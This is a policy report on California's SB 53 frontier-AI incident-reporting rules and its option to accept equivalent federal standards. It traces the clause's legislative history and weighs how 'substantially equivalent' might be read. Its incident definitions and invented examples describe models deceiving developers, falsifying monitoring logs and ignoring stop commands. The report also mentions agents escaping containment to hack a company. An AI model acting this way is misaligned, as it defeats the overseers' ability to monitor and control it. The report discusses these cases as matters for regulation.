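# California's SB 53 and the Option to Report AI Safety Incidents Under Equivalent Federal Standards

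## What SB 53 makes AI developers report, and the federal alternative

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at these "frontier" models. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who raise alarms. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates California's response to earthquakes and wildfires.

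The reporting duty exists because AI companies know far more about their models than governments do, and because legislators found the companies' voluntary disclosures uneven. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave the public exposed. According to the report, SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks, including incident reports.

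The equivalence clause, subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, lets OES accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own. The state's rules on who must report, what they must report, and how quickly determine what a federal standard would have to match.

### Who must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, puts the reporting duty on every "frontier developer," meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many distinct tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models, but a program that only reads X-rays would not qualify as one, however much computing its training took.

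Computing power used in later work on a model counts too. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on an original training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The company is then a frontier developer, although neither stage crossed the threshold alone. A company that starts a run intending to cross the threshold is covered from the start. The definition does not depend on location or on whether the model is on sale.

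A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a start-up with $30 million in sales would count as large if a corporation with billions in revenue controlled it. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones have SB 53's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

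These thresholds may change. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out a yearly review of the three definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of the act. The Legislature would have to amend the statute to adopt any changes.

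### What counts as an incident

Much of the law rests on the term "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature defined in section 22757.11. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Size alone is not enough. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

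- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. Harm from a model combined with other software counts only if the model materially contributed to it. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage, so a cyberattack that cut a bank's market value by $5 billion and did no other harm would not meet the threshold.

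A "critical safety incident" is the thing a developer must actually report. The same section lists four kinds, given here with invented examples.

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model responds. Example: thieves copy a model's weights, remove its safeguards and use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.
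- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Example: an AI agent, acting without human supervision, attacks a regional power grid and causes $1.5 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results. Example: a model running equipment in a chemical plant ignores the operators' commands to stop, and a worker suffers burns.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Example: a model doing routine programming inside the company falsifies the logs that its overseers read, in order to hide that it has been building tools for attacking power stations.

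Unlike the other three, the fourth kind needs no victim. Deception does not count, however, if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Researchers often set up such tests, for instance by giving a model a reason to lie and watching what it does. Without the exception, developers might have to report to the state every test that succeeded in eliciting deception. The exception requires a developer to judge whether an evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior" or merely happened to produce it.

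News accounts tend to shorten this list. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) limited reportable incidents to those involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which leaves out deception. The article is right that the bar is high. When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state's position was that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Newsom has since asked for recommendations on widening the definition in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), but the order did not change the law.

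### What a report contains, and when it is due

Section 22757.13 of SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a mechanism that developers and the public can use to report critical safety incidents. A report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short, plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The last item is included because companies often use a model themselves for months before releasing it, and an incident in that period counts just as much as one after release. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the portal, which accepts confidential submissions.

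The four required items do not include the model's name, the number of people harmed, the cause, or what the company has done to prevent a repeat, though the "short and plain statement" might well cover some of this. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. A federal standard could require considerably more information and still be weaker overall if it covered fewer incidents or allowed more time to report them.

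A developer ordinarily has 15 days from the day it discovers an incident to report it. If a model injures someone on 1 March and the developer finds out on 20 March, the report is due by 4 April. The act does not define discovery, so it is unclear whether the 15 days start when an engineer first suspects an incident or when the company concludes that the event meets the legal test.

A developer that learns an incident poses an imminent threat of death or serious physical injury must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority. This may be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and it need not be OES. In the power grid example, a call to the FBI might satisfy the rule if the attack were still under way. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one, and the drafting leaves some doubt about whether the developer must also file with OES afterwards, so a cautious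 company would report to both.

OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. OES or the Attorney General may pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. The public instead gets an annual OES report with anonymized and aggregated information, starting on 1 January 2027.

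Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce SB 53's reporting requirement. Under section 22757.15 of the California Legislature's text, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty provision does not cover them.

### The equivalence clause

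Under SB 53's equivalence clause, OES may adopt a regulation designating one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents. A designated document must set standards for critical safety incident reporting that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California. A frontier developer can then declare to OES that it intends to comply by following the federal standard. After that, the state treats the developer as complying with the state reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates SB 53. This treatment lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or OES revokes the designation, which OES must do if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

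There is a decent case that the federal option strengthens SB 53, but it could also let weak federal standards replace the state duty. Federal guidance ordinarily binds nobody, yet a developer that opted into a designated guidance document could face legal consequences in California for ignoring it. Companies would also avoid two sets of paperwork for one incident, and a stricter federal standard would require more of the developers that chose it. However, a developer on the federal route might never send California a report. The outcome would then depend on how good the federal standard was and how carefully OES had judged it to be equivalent. If OES accepted a lax document, SB 53's reporting duty would remain in law, but the state would learn less about what was going wrong, which would weaken a law meant to collect evidence.

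The federal alternative is less pressing while the federal government has not acted, but it could still matter. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (Random Lengths News, September 2026), an article sharply critical of Washington, stated that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. In his executive order that month, Newsom made a similar complaint about federal action in general, though he has political reasons for drawing the contrast. Because the clause covers guidance as well as legislation, a federal agency could publish guidance for possible designation without Congress passing a law.

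The equivalence clause leaves the decision with the state, at least formally. OES chooses whether to designate a federal standard, and each company then chooses whether to use it. Preemption is different because federal law overrides state law whether or not the state agrees. Section 5 of the act separately provides that SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

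The federal option also covers only incident reporting. The deemed compliance extends to "this section", meaning section 22757.13, so a large frontier developer on the federal route would still have the duties in section 22757.12. It would have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must also address how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the state would keep some control over incident handling even without receiving the reports. The developer would also have to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and send OES periodic summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

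The whistleblower rules are also outside the clause because they are in the Labor Code. They protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They define such incidents somewhat more broadly, so a theft of model weights that damages property counts even if nobody is hurt. These employees may go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated SB 53. Failing to meet a designated federal standard is a violation of SB 53, so an employee who saw a company on the federal route conceal an incident it should have reported could tell the Attorney General, and the company could not lawfully retaliate.

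## How the clause entered the bill in 2025

SB 53 was California's second attempt at a law on frontier models. Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols before training, outside audits and a way to shut down a dangerous model. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reprints, he accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress". He also pointed to the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks; that federal body has since been renamed CAISI. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. So he was already thinking about how a state law should fit with federal standards before OpenAI wrote to him about it.

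### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On 11 August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent Newsom a letter on state AI rules. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU Code of Practice, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, such as CAISI. The EU code is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Lehane did not name SB 53, and his request covered whatever California might require of frontier developers.

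He argued mainly that the EU code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, so a second set would add cost and inconsistency. He also argued that federal and European bodies could carry out reviews that a state "simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He warned that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws while their American rivals bore the burden, and that California risked creating a "CEQA for AI innovation". In a summary of the letter published the next day, OpenAI (2025) blamed CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act, for making it much harder to build housing. It also warned of a "patchwork" of state rules, with about 1,000 AI bills moving through state legislatures that year.

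The duplication argument is reasonable, since filing two reports on one incident does little for safety. But it depends on a federal reporting duty, and the federal example in the letter was an agreement to evaluate models, not a duty to report accidents. The expertise argument has a similar gap, because although a state may well be unable to test a model against classified information about weapons, it can still receive a report that someone has been hurt.

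OpenAI also stood to gain immediately. It had already committed to CAISI evaluations and said in its 12 August summary that it had signed the EU code, so under its own proposal it would have met California's requirements before the Legislature finished the bill.

The most detailed published criticism was *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), a Substack essay. It calls the proposal a "safe harbor", a rule that protects a company from one law because it has met some other standard. Lehane did not use the term. The essay distinguishes harmonization, in which governments align their definitions and cut paperwork but each keeps its power to enforce, from substitution, in which meeting one framework automatically counts as meeting another. According to the essay, Lehane was asking for substitution and calling it harmonization.

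Two of the essay's supporting points seem particularly strong:

- The EU code is voluntary and serves to demonstrate compliance with a binding law. If California had accepted a signature on the code, it would have kept fewer means of enforcement than the EU did.
- CAISI agreements are individual, voluntary arrangements with a focus on national security. Their results may be classified, and California cannot enforce them.

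Several passages that the essay presents as quotations from the letter do not appear there, which weakens it as evidence. The errors do not help its case, though, because the essay describes a request to accept compliance with outside frameworks, whereas Lehane asked the state to accept a signature, a much weaker condition. The author conceded that California should not run its own tests on classified biological threats, but argued that requiring incident reports was well within the state's abilities.

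nomadsvagabonds wrote in the week after 29 August, so the target was OpenAI's request and not the clause that the Legislature eventually passed. One line in the essay bears on the clause anyway. It argues that federal law should displace state law only when the federal standard "meets or exceeds" the state's protections, which is close to the condition that lawmakers soon adopted.

### The amendments of 5 September

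The 8 July version of SB 53 had no equivalence clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed that version's provisions in its analysis for a 16 July hearing. Developers would have had to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days, and none of the listed provisions let them follow a federal standard instead. Another provision would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but only after considering similar thresholds in federal law, federal guidance and international standards.

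The committee proposed its own amendments at that hearing, including a 24-hour deadline for imminent threats and third-party audits from 2030. None concerned federal reporting standards. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CA SB53* (2025), lists an Assembly amendment on 17 July and two more in September.

The first round of September amendments followed an Appropriations Committee vote on 29 August, and the Assembly wrote them into the bill on 2 September. They removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Incident reports would apparently still go to the Attorney General. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published just after the cuts, described enforcement as depending on whistleblowers and on incident reports to the Attorney General's office.

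The second round, on 5 September, was a much larger rewrite. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), it enacted the Transparency in Frontier AI Act and directed incident reports to OES. It also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The Assembly returned the bill to the privacy committee, whose analysis for the 11 September hearing lists the equivalence clause as item 24 of the bill's provisions.

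The clause almost certainly first appeared on 5 September 2025, because it gives a power to OES, which became the recipient of incident reports only in that day's version of the bill. At a hearing on the amendments, Wiener said the Attorney General would "no longer have the authority to issue regulations", according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The same amendments let OES issue more limited regulations specifying which federal standards would count.

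Legislators had little time to consider the clause. The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1 on 11 September, and the Assembly passed it by 59 to 7 the next day. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 on 13 September, eight days after the clause appeared. The committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

Legislative analyses of the bill gave the clause little attention. The privacy committee listed 13 ways in which lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and the clause is not among them. That is weak evidence that nobody thought of it as a concession to industry, because the list is incomplete. The Assembly floor analysis repeats the same 13 items as recent amendments and also leaves out the clause, which was certainly a recent amendment. The floor analysis does refer to the clause indirectly in its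 cost estimates, which note that OES may need money to "adopt regulations" if warranted. The privacy committee's list of provisions shows no other power that would require OES to write regulations.

The Senate floor analysis also leaves the clause out of its nine-point summary of the bill. But other parts of the analysis do not reflect the rewrite either. The summary correctly lists OES as the recipient of reports, while the author's statement has them going to the Attorney General and the cost estimate has the Department of Justice reviewing them. Because the analysis reused old material, the omission is weak evidence that senators thought the clause unimportant, but a senator relying on the summary would not have learned that the clause existed.

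Only the privacy committee explained the clause's purpose in these documents, writing that it "may lay the framework for a national standard for adverse event reporting". The committee was thus presenting the clause as a way for California to influence federal policy. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, described the clause more modestly, as a design that would accommodate any future federal requirements.

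### What OpenAI asked for and what the Legislature passed

| | OpenAI's request, August 2025 | The clause as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| State duties affected | All state requirements for frontier developers | Incident reporting only |
| Outside standards accepted | The EU Code of Practice or similar frameworks, and safety agreements with federal agencies | Federal laws, regulations and guidance documents |
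| How a standard qualifies | No review or approval step proposed | OES adopts a regulation, after finding the standard at least substantially equivalent |
| What a company must do | Sign | Declare its intent to use the federal standard, then meet it |

The clause the California Legislature passed differs from the request in every row. Signing the EU code has no effect under the clause. An agreement with CAISI probably has no effect either, because an agreement between an agency and one company is not a law or a regulation, and calling it guidance would be a stretch. The act's separate exception for federal contracts is closer to what Lehane wanted, but it would not help a company whose CAISI agreement left it free to report incidents to California.

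The objection in *The Safe Harbor Trap* still partly applies to the narrower version. A company that meets a designated federal standard is treated as having met the state's, which is substitution by the essay's definition. But the essay's main concern was that the state would lose its power to enforce, and under this version the state keeps much of that power, because failing to meet the federal standard would still violate SB 53.

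### Whether the letter led to the clause

On 11 August, Lehane asked the Governor to recognize federal standards, and 25 days later the bill contained a clause that did so. The request could plausibly have led to the clause, because the Governor's office received OpenAI's letter and also worked on the bill. In the office's announcement of the signing, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", but he did not say which parts the office had refined.

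None of this shows that the letter caused the clause. The September analyses do not name anyone who asked for the clause. The committee reprinted much of a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. In those passages, the groups complained that the 15-day deadline was inflexible and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, but they neither requested a federal alternative nor welcomed the one in the bill.

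There were other reasons to add such a clause. Newsom had cited federal guidance in his 2024 veto, and the July bill already directed the Attorney General to consider federal thresholds, a month before Lehane wrote. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations". A drafter who wanted to address the common complaint about patchworks while keeping the state's standard might have written a similar clause without OpenAI's letter.

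From this evidence, I think the letter probably added to existing pressure and that OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted. Evidence of a direct link would have to come from the drafting process, such as correspondence between the Governor's staff and Wiener's office in the last week of August.

### The signing message and the companies' reactions

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. The official announcement did not mention the clause, but he gave it a paragraph in his message to the Senate. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, wrote that if the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", California would need to act so that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". He added that SB 53 met this obligation "by authorizing a compliance pathway for critical incident-reporting requirements".

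Lehane had raised the same worry about duplication. Newsom's answer depended on a federal standard coming first and protecting people at least as well as the state's. His phrase "maintain or exceed" is, if anything, slightly stricter than the statute, which accepts a standard that is "substantially equivalent". OES could cite the signing message when deciding on a designation, but the message does not change the law, so OES would still have to apply the statute's wording.

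Newsom also encouraged the Legislature to monitor federal action and, if federal standards were adopted, to "ensure alignment with those standards" while "maintaining the high bar established by SB 53". The clause covers only incident reports, so any wider alignment would need a new bill. Alignment and the high bar could also conflict. If Congress passed a weaker reporting law that did not preempt California's, legislators could align with it or keep the high bar, and Newsom did not say in his message which should come first. The statute resolves this conflict for incident reports, since OES may not designate a weaker standard.

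OpenAI's spokesperson praised SB 53 for creating a path toward harmonization with the federal government, the part of the law closest to the company's August request. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised its transparency requirements but said federal standards were still essential to avoid a patchwork of rules.

Anthropic had explained its reasons at more length before the vote, in a letter reprinted in the Legislature's analyses. It wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" and that, without legal requirements, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Anthropic wanted binding state rules in the meantime, whereas OpenAI had asked in August 2025 to satisfy such rules by signing other commitments. OpenAI had changed its position on state reporting rules by August 2026.

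## What makes a federal standard equivalent

Under subdivision (h) of section 22757.13, OES may designate a federal document only if it meets two conditions. The document must impose or state standards for critical safety incident reporting that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and it must be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk."

SB 53 does not define "substantially equivalent" or "stricter", and legislative staff did not explain the terms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote only that federal documents must "meet specified conditions". OES would have to interpret the terms using the statute's wording and purposes, and how California's courts and officials have read similar phrases in other laws.

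### Two conditions, both required

The statute requires a federal document to meet "all of the following conditions", but a client summary that the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) published the week of the signing joined the two conditions with "or". On that reading, OES could designate a federal guide to testing models for biological weapons risk that never mentioned incidents, and a company could meet its duty to report by following that guide.

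Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) omits the condition about catastrophic risk. It also describes the federal option as one for "larger" providers, although any frontier developer may use it. A company that relied on this summary could misjudge which federal documents might qualify.

To meet the condition about catastrophic risk, a document must be intended to address that risk, even if it already helps in practice. Suppose a federal rule required hospitals and their software suppliers to report any cyberattack within 24 hours. It would sometimes lead to reports of attacks by AI models, and its deadline would be far shorter than SB 53's 15 days. But its purpose would be to protect hospitals, so OES would struggle to find that it was intended to detect catastrophic AI risk.

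The text does not appear to require that addressing catastrophic risk be a federal document's only purpose. A federal AI law aimed at fraud, discrimination and mass-casualty accidents could presumably meet this condition because of the last of these. It is less clear how closely the federal definition of catastrophe must match California's definition of catastrophic risk, which Congress is unlikely to copy word for word. The Legislature directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which would help OES accept a federal document that addresses much the same disasters under a different definition. OES would find it harder to use that instruction to justify accepting less reporting, because the Legislature also found timely incident reports to be "essential".

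### The elements of a reporting standard

Under subdivision (h), OES compares a federal document with the reporting standards "required by this section", meaning section 22757.13. Other parts of the act are relevant to the comparison only where the reporting duty depends on them. The comparison must include the definition of a critical safety incident in section 22757.11, because nobody could apply the duty without it. The civil penalty in section 22757.15 is not part of the comparison, since the duty makes sense without it.

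The table breaks the state's standard into six elements.

| Element | California's rule | How subdivision (h) treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue | Leaves it to OES |
| Which incidents | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Requires a comparison, but OES decides how much difference to allow |
| How fast | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Requires a comparison, but OES decides how much difference to allow |
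| What content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Requires a comparison, but California asks for little |
| To whom | OES, or an appropriate authority in an emergency | Removes any need to report to California |
| What enforcement | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, for large frontier developers only | Probably leaves it out of the comparison |

**Who reports.** A federal rule might cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which would be narrower than SB 53. Because the federal route is optional, smaller developers could keep reporting to OES, and California would lose no reports. But a smaller developer could also declare for the federal route and claim to be in compliance even though the federal rule required nothing of it. OES could try to prevent this by limiting the designation to developers that the federal rule covers, though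 subdivision (h) does not mention such limits.

The range of incidents a federal standard covers probably matters most, because even a fast and detailed reporting rule is no use for an incident it does not cover. According to the committee, amendments to the bill narrowed some of the state's categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". A federal rule could therefore match most of California's list without covering near misses. The exception is deception of the developer, which an agency could easily leave out if it modeled its rule on accident reporting in other industries.

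Reporting deadlines are easy to compare only if they start at the same point. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident, so a federal deadline of 10 days from the end of the company's internal investigation could fall weeks after California's. A federal document would also need to address California's 24-hour rule for imminent threats, because that rule is in the same section of the law as the 15-day deadline.

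Most federal forms would ask for a date and a description. The question most likely to be missing is whether the incident involved internal use of a model, since a federal agency might not ask this if it were thinking only of products on sale.

Under paragraph (1)(B), a federal document can qualify without requiring companies to report to California. The text does not specify who must receive the reports instead. A document that told companies to notify only a trade association would be hard to accept as equivalent, because the Legislature's findings describe reporting as a way to keep "public authorities" informed.

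Subdivision (h) does not mention penalties or inspections. Once a developer declares that it will use the federal route, California supplies its own enforcement. The Legislature can require comparable enforcement when it wants to, as it did in a California climate law, discussed below, that makes it a separate finding.

Section 22757.13 also gives OES duties, such as reviewing developers' reports and publishing an annual summary. Because these duties fall on the agency, they are probably not "standards or requirements for critical safety incident reporting". If they are not, a federal rule could be equivalent even if the agency receiving the reports did not review them or publish anything about them.

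### Guidance that binds nobody

Federal guidance is ordinarily not binding, so the drafters included documents that impose "or state" standards. OES would compare the guidance's standards with the state's requirements, and would not disqualify the guidance for being voluntary.

Suppose federal guidance said that developers "should report" all four kinds of incident within 10 days. This deadline is stricter than SB 53's 15 days, but developers would not have to follow the guidance. If OES designated the guidance and a developer declared its intent to follow it, it would in effect become mandatory for that developer in California.

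Federal guidance can serve as an equivalent standard only if it is precise. Agencies often use terms such as "where appropriate" or "as soon as practicable", which leave the decision to the reader. If the guidance told developers to "consider reporting" serious incidents, a company could meet the standard by considering a report and deciding against it. California would then have nothing to enforce, even if the guidance listed all the right incidents. OES would need to check whether a developer could follow the guidance exactly and still report nothing.

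### How California has read similar words

Section 299.2 of California's Family Code also uses the phrase "substantially equivalent." It recognizes a legal union from another state, other than a marriage, if it is substantially equivalent to a California domestic partnership. In *Marriage of G.C. and R.W.* (2018), the California Court of Appeal interpreted the phrase in that section for the first time. Two men had entered a domestic partnership in New Jersey in 2004, married in Connecticut in 2009 and later moved to California, where they divorced. R.W. wanted the court to treat 2004 as the start of their union.

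The court held that the other state's union had to be "substantively comparable" to California's, whatever its name. California gave domestic partners all the rights and duties of spouses. New Jersey gave them some rights, such as making medical decisions for an incapacitated partner, but its courts did not have to divide the couple's property fairly when the partnership ended. The court found that the two sets of rights "differ dramatically" and kept 2009 as the date.

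R.W. had also argued that the unions were equivalent as long as both states defined domestic partners similarly. The court rejected this because equivalence depended on the legal rights the partnership carried. Under the same reasoning, a federal standard would not qualify under SB 53 if it used the term "critical safety incident" but attached only minimal duties to it. A federal rule that used different terms could still qualify if it required much the same reports.

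The case shows that a California court will give the words "substantially equivalent" some effect. The court rejected R.W.'s reading partly because it would have given those words none. The case does not show how much difference is too much, because the two partnership laws were so far apart that the court did not have to decide. Family status is also very different from incident reporting.

State officials have had to make comparisons more like SB 53's under section 12894 of the Government Code, a climate law. California runs a cap-and-trade program, in which companies need a permit for each ton of greenhouse gas they emit and can trade the permits. Before California links its program with another jurisdiction's, the Governor must find that the other jurisdiction's requirements are "equivalent to or stricter than" California's. This wording is very close to SB 53's but lacks "substantially,"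 so it seems, if anything, more demanding.

The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Advice to the Governor* (2017) applied it to Ontario. State lawyers wrote that the province's requirements "need not be identical" and judged its emission goals "overall". Ontario planned to cut emissions to 15% below their 1990 level by 2020, while California aimed only to return to that level. For 2030, Ontario's goal was 37% below 1990 and California's was 40%. The lawyers concluded that Ontario's much stricter 2020 goal "more than compensates" for its slightly weaker 2030 goal. The Governor's Office accepted the advice and found all four requirements satisfied.

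This letter is the closest thing to an official answer on how to weigh a strict element against a weak one. If the Department of Justice allowed a trade-off under wording without "substantially", OES could reasonably claim at least as much discretion under SB 53. But the letter is only legal advice, no court ruled on the comparison, and state climate officials wanted the link.

The California Air Resources Board's *Discussion of Findings Required by Government Code section 12894* (2013) offers a more methodical example, from the earlier link with Québec. The board compared the emission goals of California's and Québec's programs, the gases and companies they covered, how companies measured and verified emissions, and the protections against fraud. It accepted different methods where the results were similar. For example, the two programs had slightly different calculations for estimating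 data lost to a broken meter. The board also noted where Québec was stricter, such as in covering natural gas transmission pipelines.

OES could use the same method for incident reporting, although this would probably be harder. California and Québec had designed their programs together for years, and staff had compared the regulations line by line to harmonize them. Nobody has coordinated a federal AI reporting rule with California in that way. The climate test is still in use. According to the California Air Resources Board's *California and Quebec sign agreement with Washington*, the Governor would have to make the same finding before California could link its program with Washington State's.

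### A 72-hour rule that covers only deaths

Suppose a federal agency required every frontier developer to report to it, within 72 hours of discovery, any incident in which the developer's model caused a death. The reports would contain everything California asks for, and the rule's stated purpose would be to detect catastrophic AI risk. OES would have to decide whether this rule is equivalent to California's.

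The deadline is realistic. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that SB 1047 had a 72-hour reporting window, as did New York's RAISE Act when Newsom signed SB 53.

The table applies both rules to the four invented incidents from earlier in the report and to one more death.

| Incident | Due under SB 53 | Due under the invented federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal a model's weights and use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | 15 days | 72 hours |
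| An unsupervised AI agent does $1.5 billion of damage to a power grid, and nobody dies | 15 days | No report |
| A model ignores commands to stop, and a worker suffers burns | 15 days | No report |
| A model falsifies logs to hide that it is building tools to attack power stations | 15 days | No report |
| A chatbot gives one user wrong advice about a drug dose, and the user dies | Ordinarily no report | 72 hours |

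The federal rule is stricter on speed in most cases, since a report would arrive up to 12 days sooner. It is weaker for imminent threats, which must be reported to the state within 24 hours. Its coverage of incidents is mostly weaker, because it misses three of the four that would be reportable in California. But it would cover the drug-dose death, which would not ordinarily fall within any of the state's four kinds of incident.

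If OES required a federal document to match the state on every element, this rule would fail. If OES judged the document as a whole, the agency's lawyers could argue that faster reports of deaths make up for missing reports of other incidents. Subdivision (h) fits either approach because it refers to "standards or requirements" that are substantially equivalent, which could mean each requirement or all of them together, and legislators did not assign a weight to any element. The Ontario advice favors judging the document as a whole, since the Department of Justice was interpreting a similar plural phrase, "program requirements".

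Even on that approach, the 72-hour rule probably should not count as equivalent. Ontario's two goals measured the same thing, so a larger cut in 2020 could partly substitute for a larger cut in 2030. Reporting a death quickly doesn't inform the government about a model that has been falsifying its logs. The Legislature wanted reports so that authorities could respond to "emerging risks", and the log case is the only one of the four cases in which the warning might come before the harm.

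A second hypothetical rule is harder to judge. It covers all four kinds of incident and requires the company to explain the cause and what it has done to prevent a repeat, but it allows 20 days instead of 15. In a joint letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, industry groups argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. An official persuaded by that argument could accept five extra days in exchange for a much fuller report. Another could answer that SB 53 already lets developers amend a report later, so the extra time adds little. The statute does not determine which official is right, and either decision would be defensible.

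OES probably could not pair two documents to meet conditions that neither meets alone. Subdivision (h) lets the agency designate "one or more" documents, but states the conditions in the singular, for "the law, regulation, or guidance document". This most naturally means that each document must qualify by itself. On that reading, the 72-hour rule would still not qualify if it were paired with a federal guide that covered only deception by models.

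### Whether weak federal standards could get in

Subdivision (h) requires OES to measure a federal document against the state's own standard, and a plainly weaker one does not qualify. This is a good answer to the simplest version of the objection that the clause lets companies swap California's rules for weaker federal ones. For example, a rule that gave companies 60 days to report deaths and covered nothing else would be weaker on both speed and coverage, with nothing to offset it. To designate it, OES would have to read "substantially equivalent" out of the statute, as R.W. tried to do with the Family Code.

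However, OES has wide discretion in borderline cases, because "substantially" allows some shortfall without specifying how much. For example, a federal rule might cover the three harm-based kinds of incident but leave out deception. OES would decide, at least in the first instance, whether covering three of the four kinds is enough or whether the rule fails because it omits the state's main source of early warning.

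The climate law involves more officials in a finding of equivalence than SB 53 does. Its text, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires the Governor to make the findings "acting in his or her independent capacity". According to the Air Resources Board's 2013 discussion, the Governor has 45 days to consider the Attorney General's advice, and the findings then go to the Legislature. Under SB 53, OES makes the comparison itself, subject to the ordinary process for adopting regulations. The climate findings still favored linking. The Department of Justice approved Ontario's rules for offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions outside the program, while they were still proposals, but warned that its analysis might change if the final rules were different.

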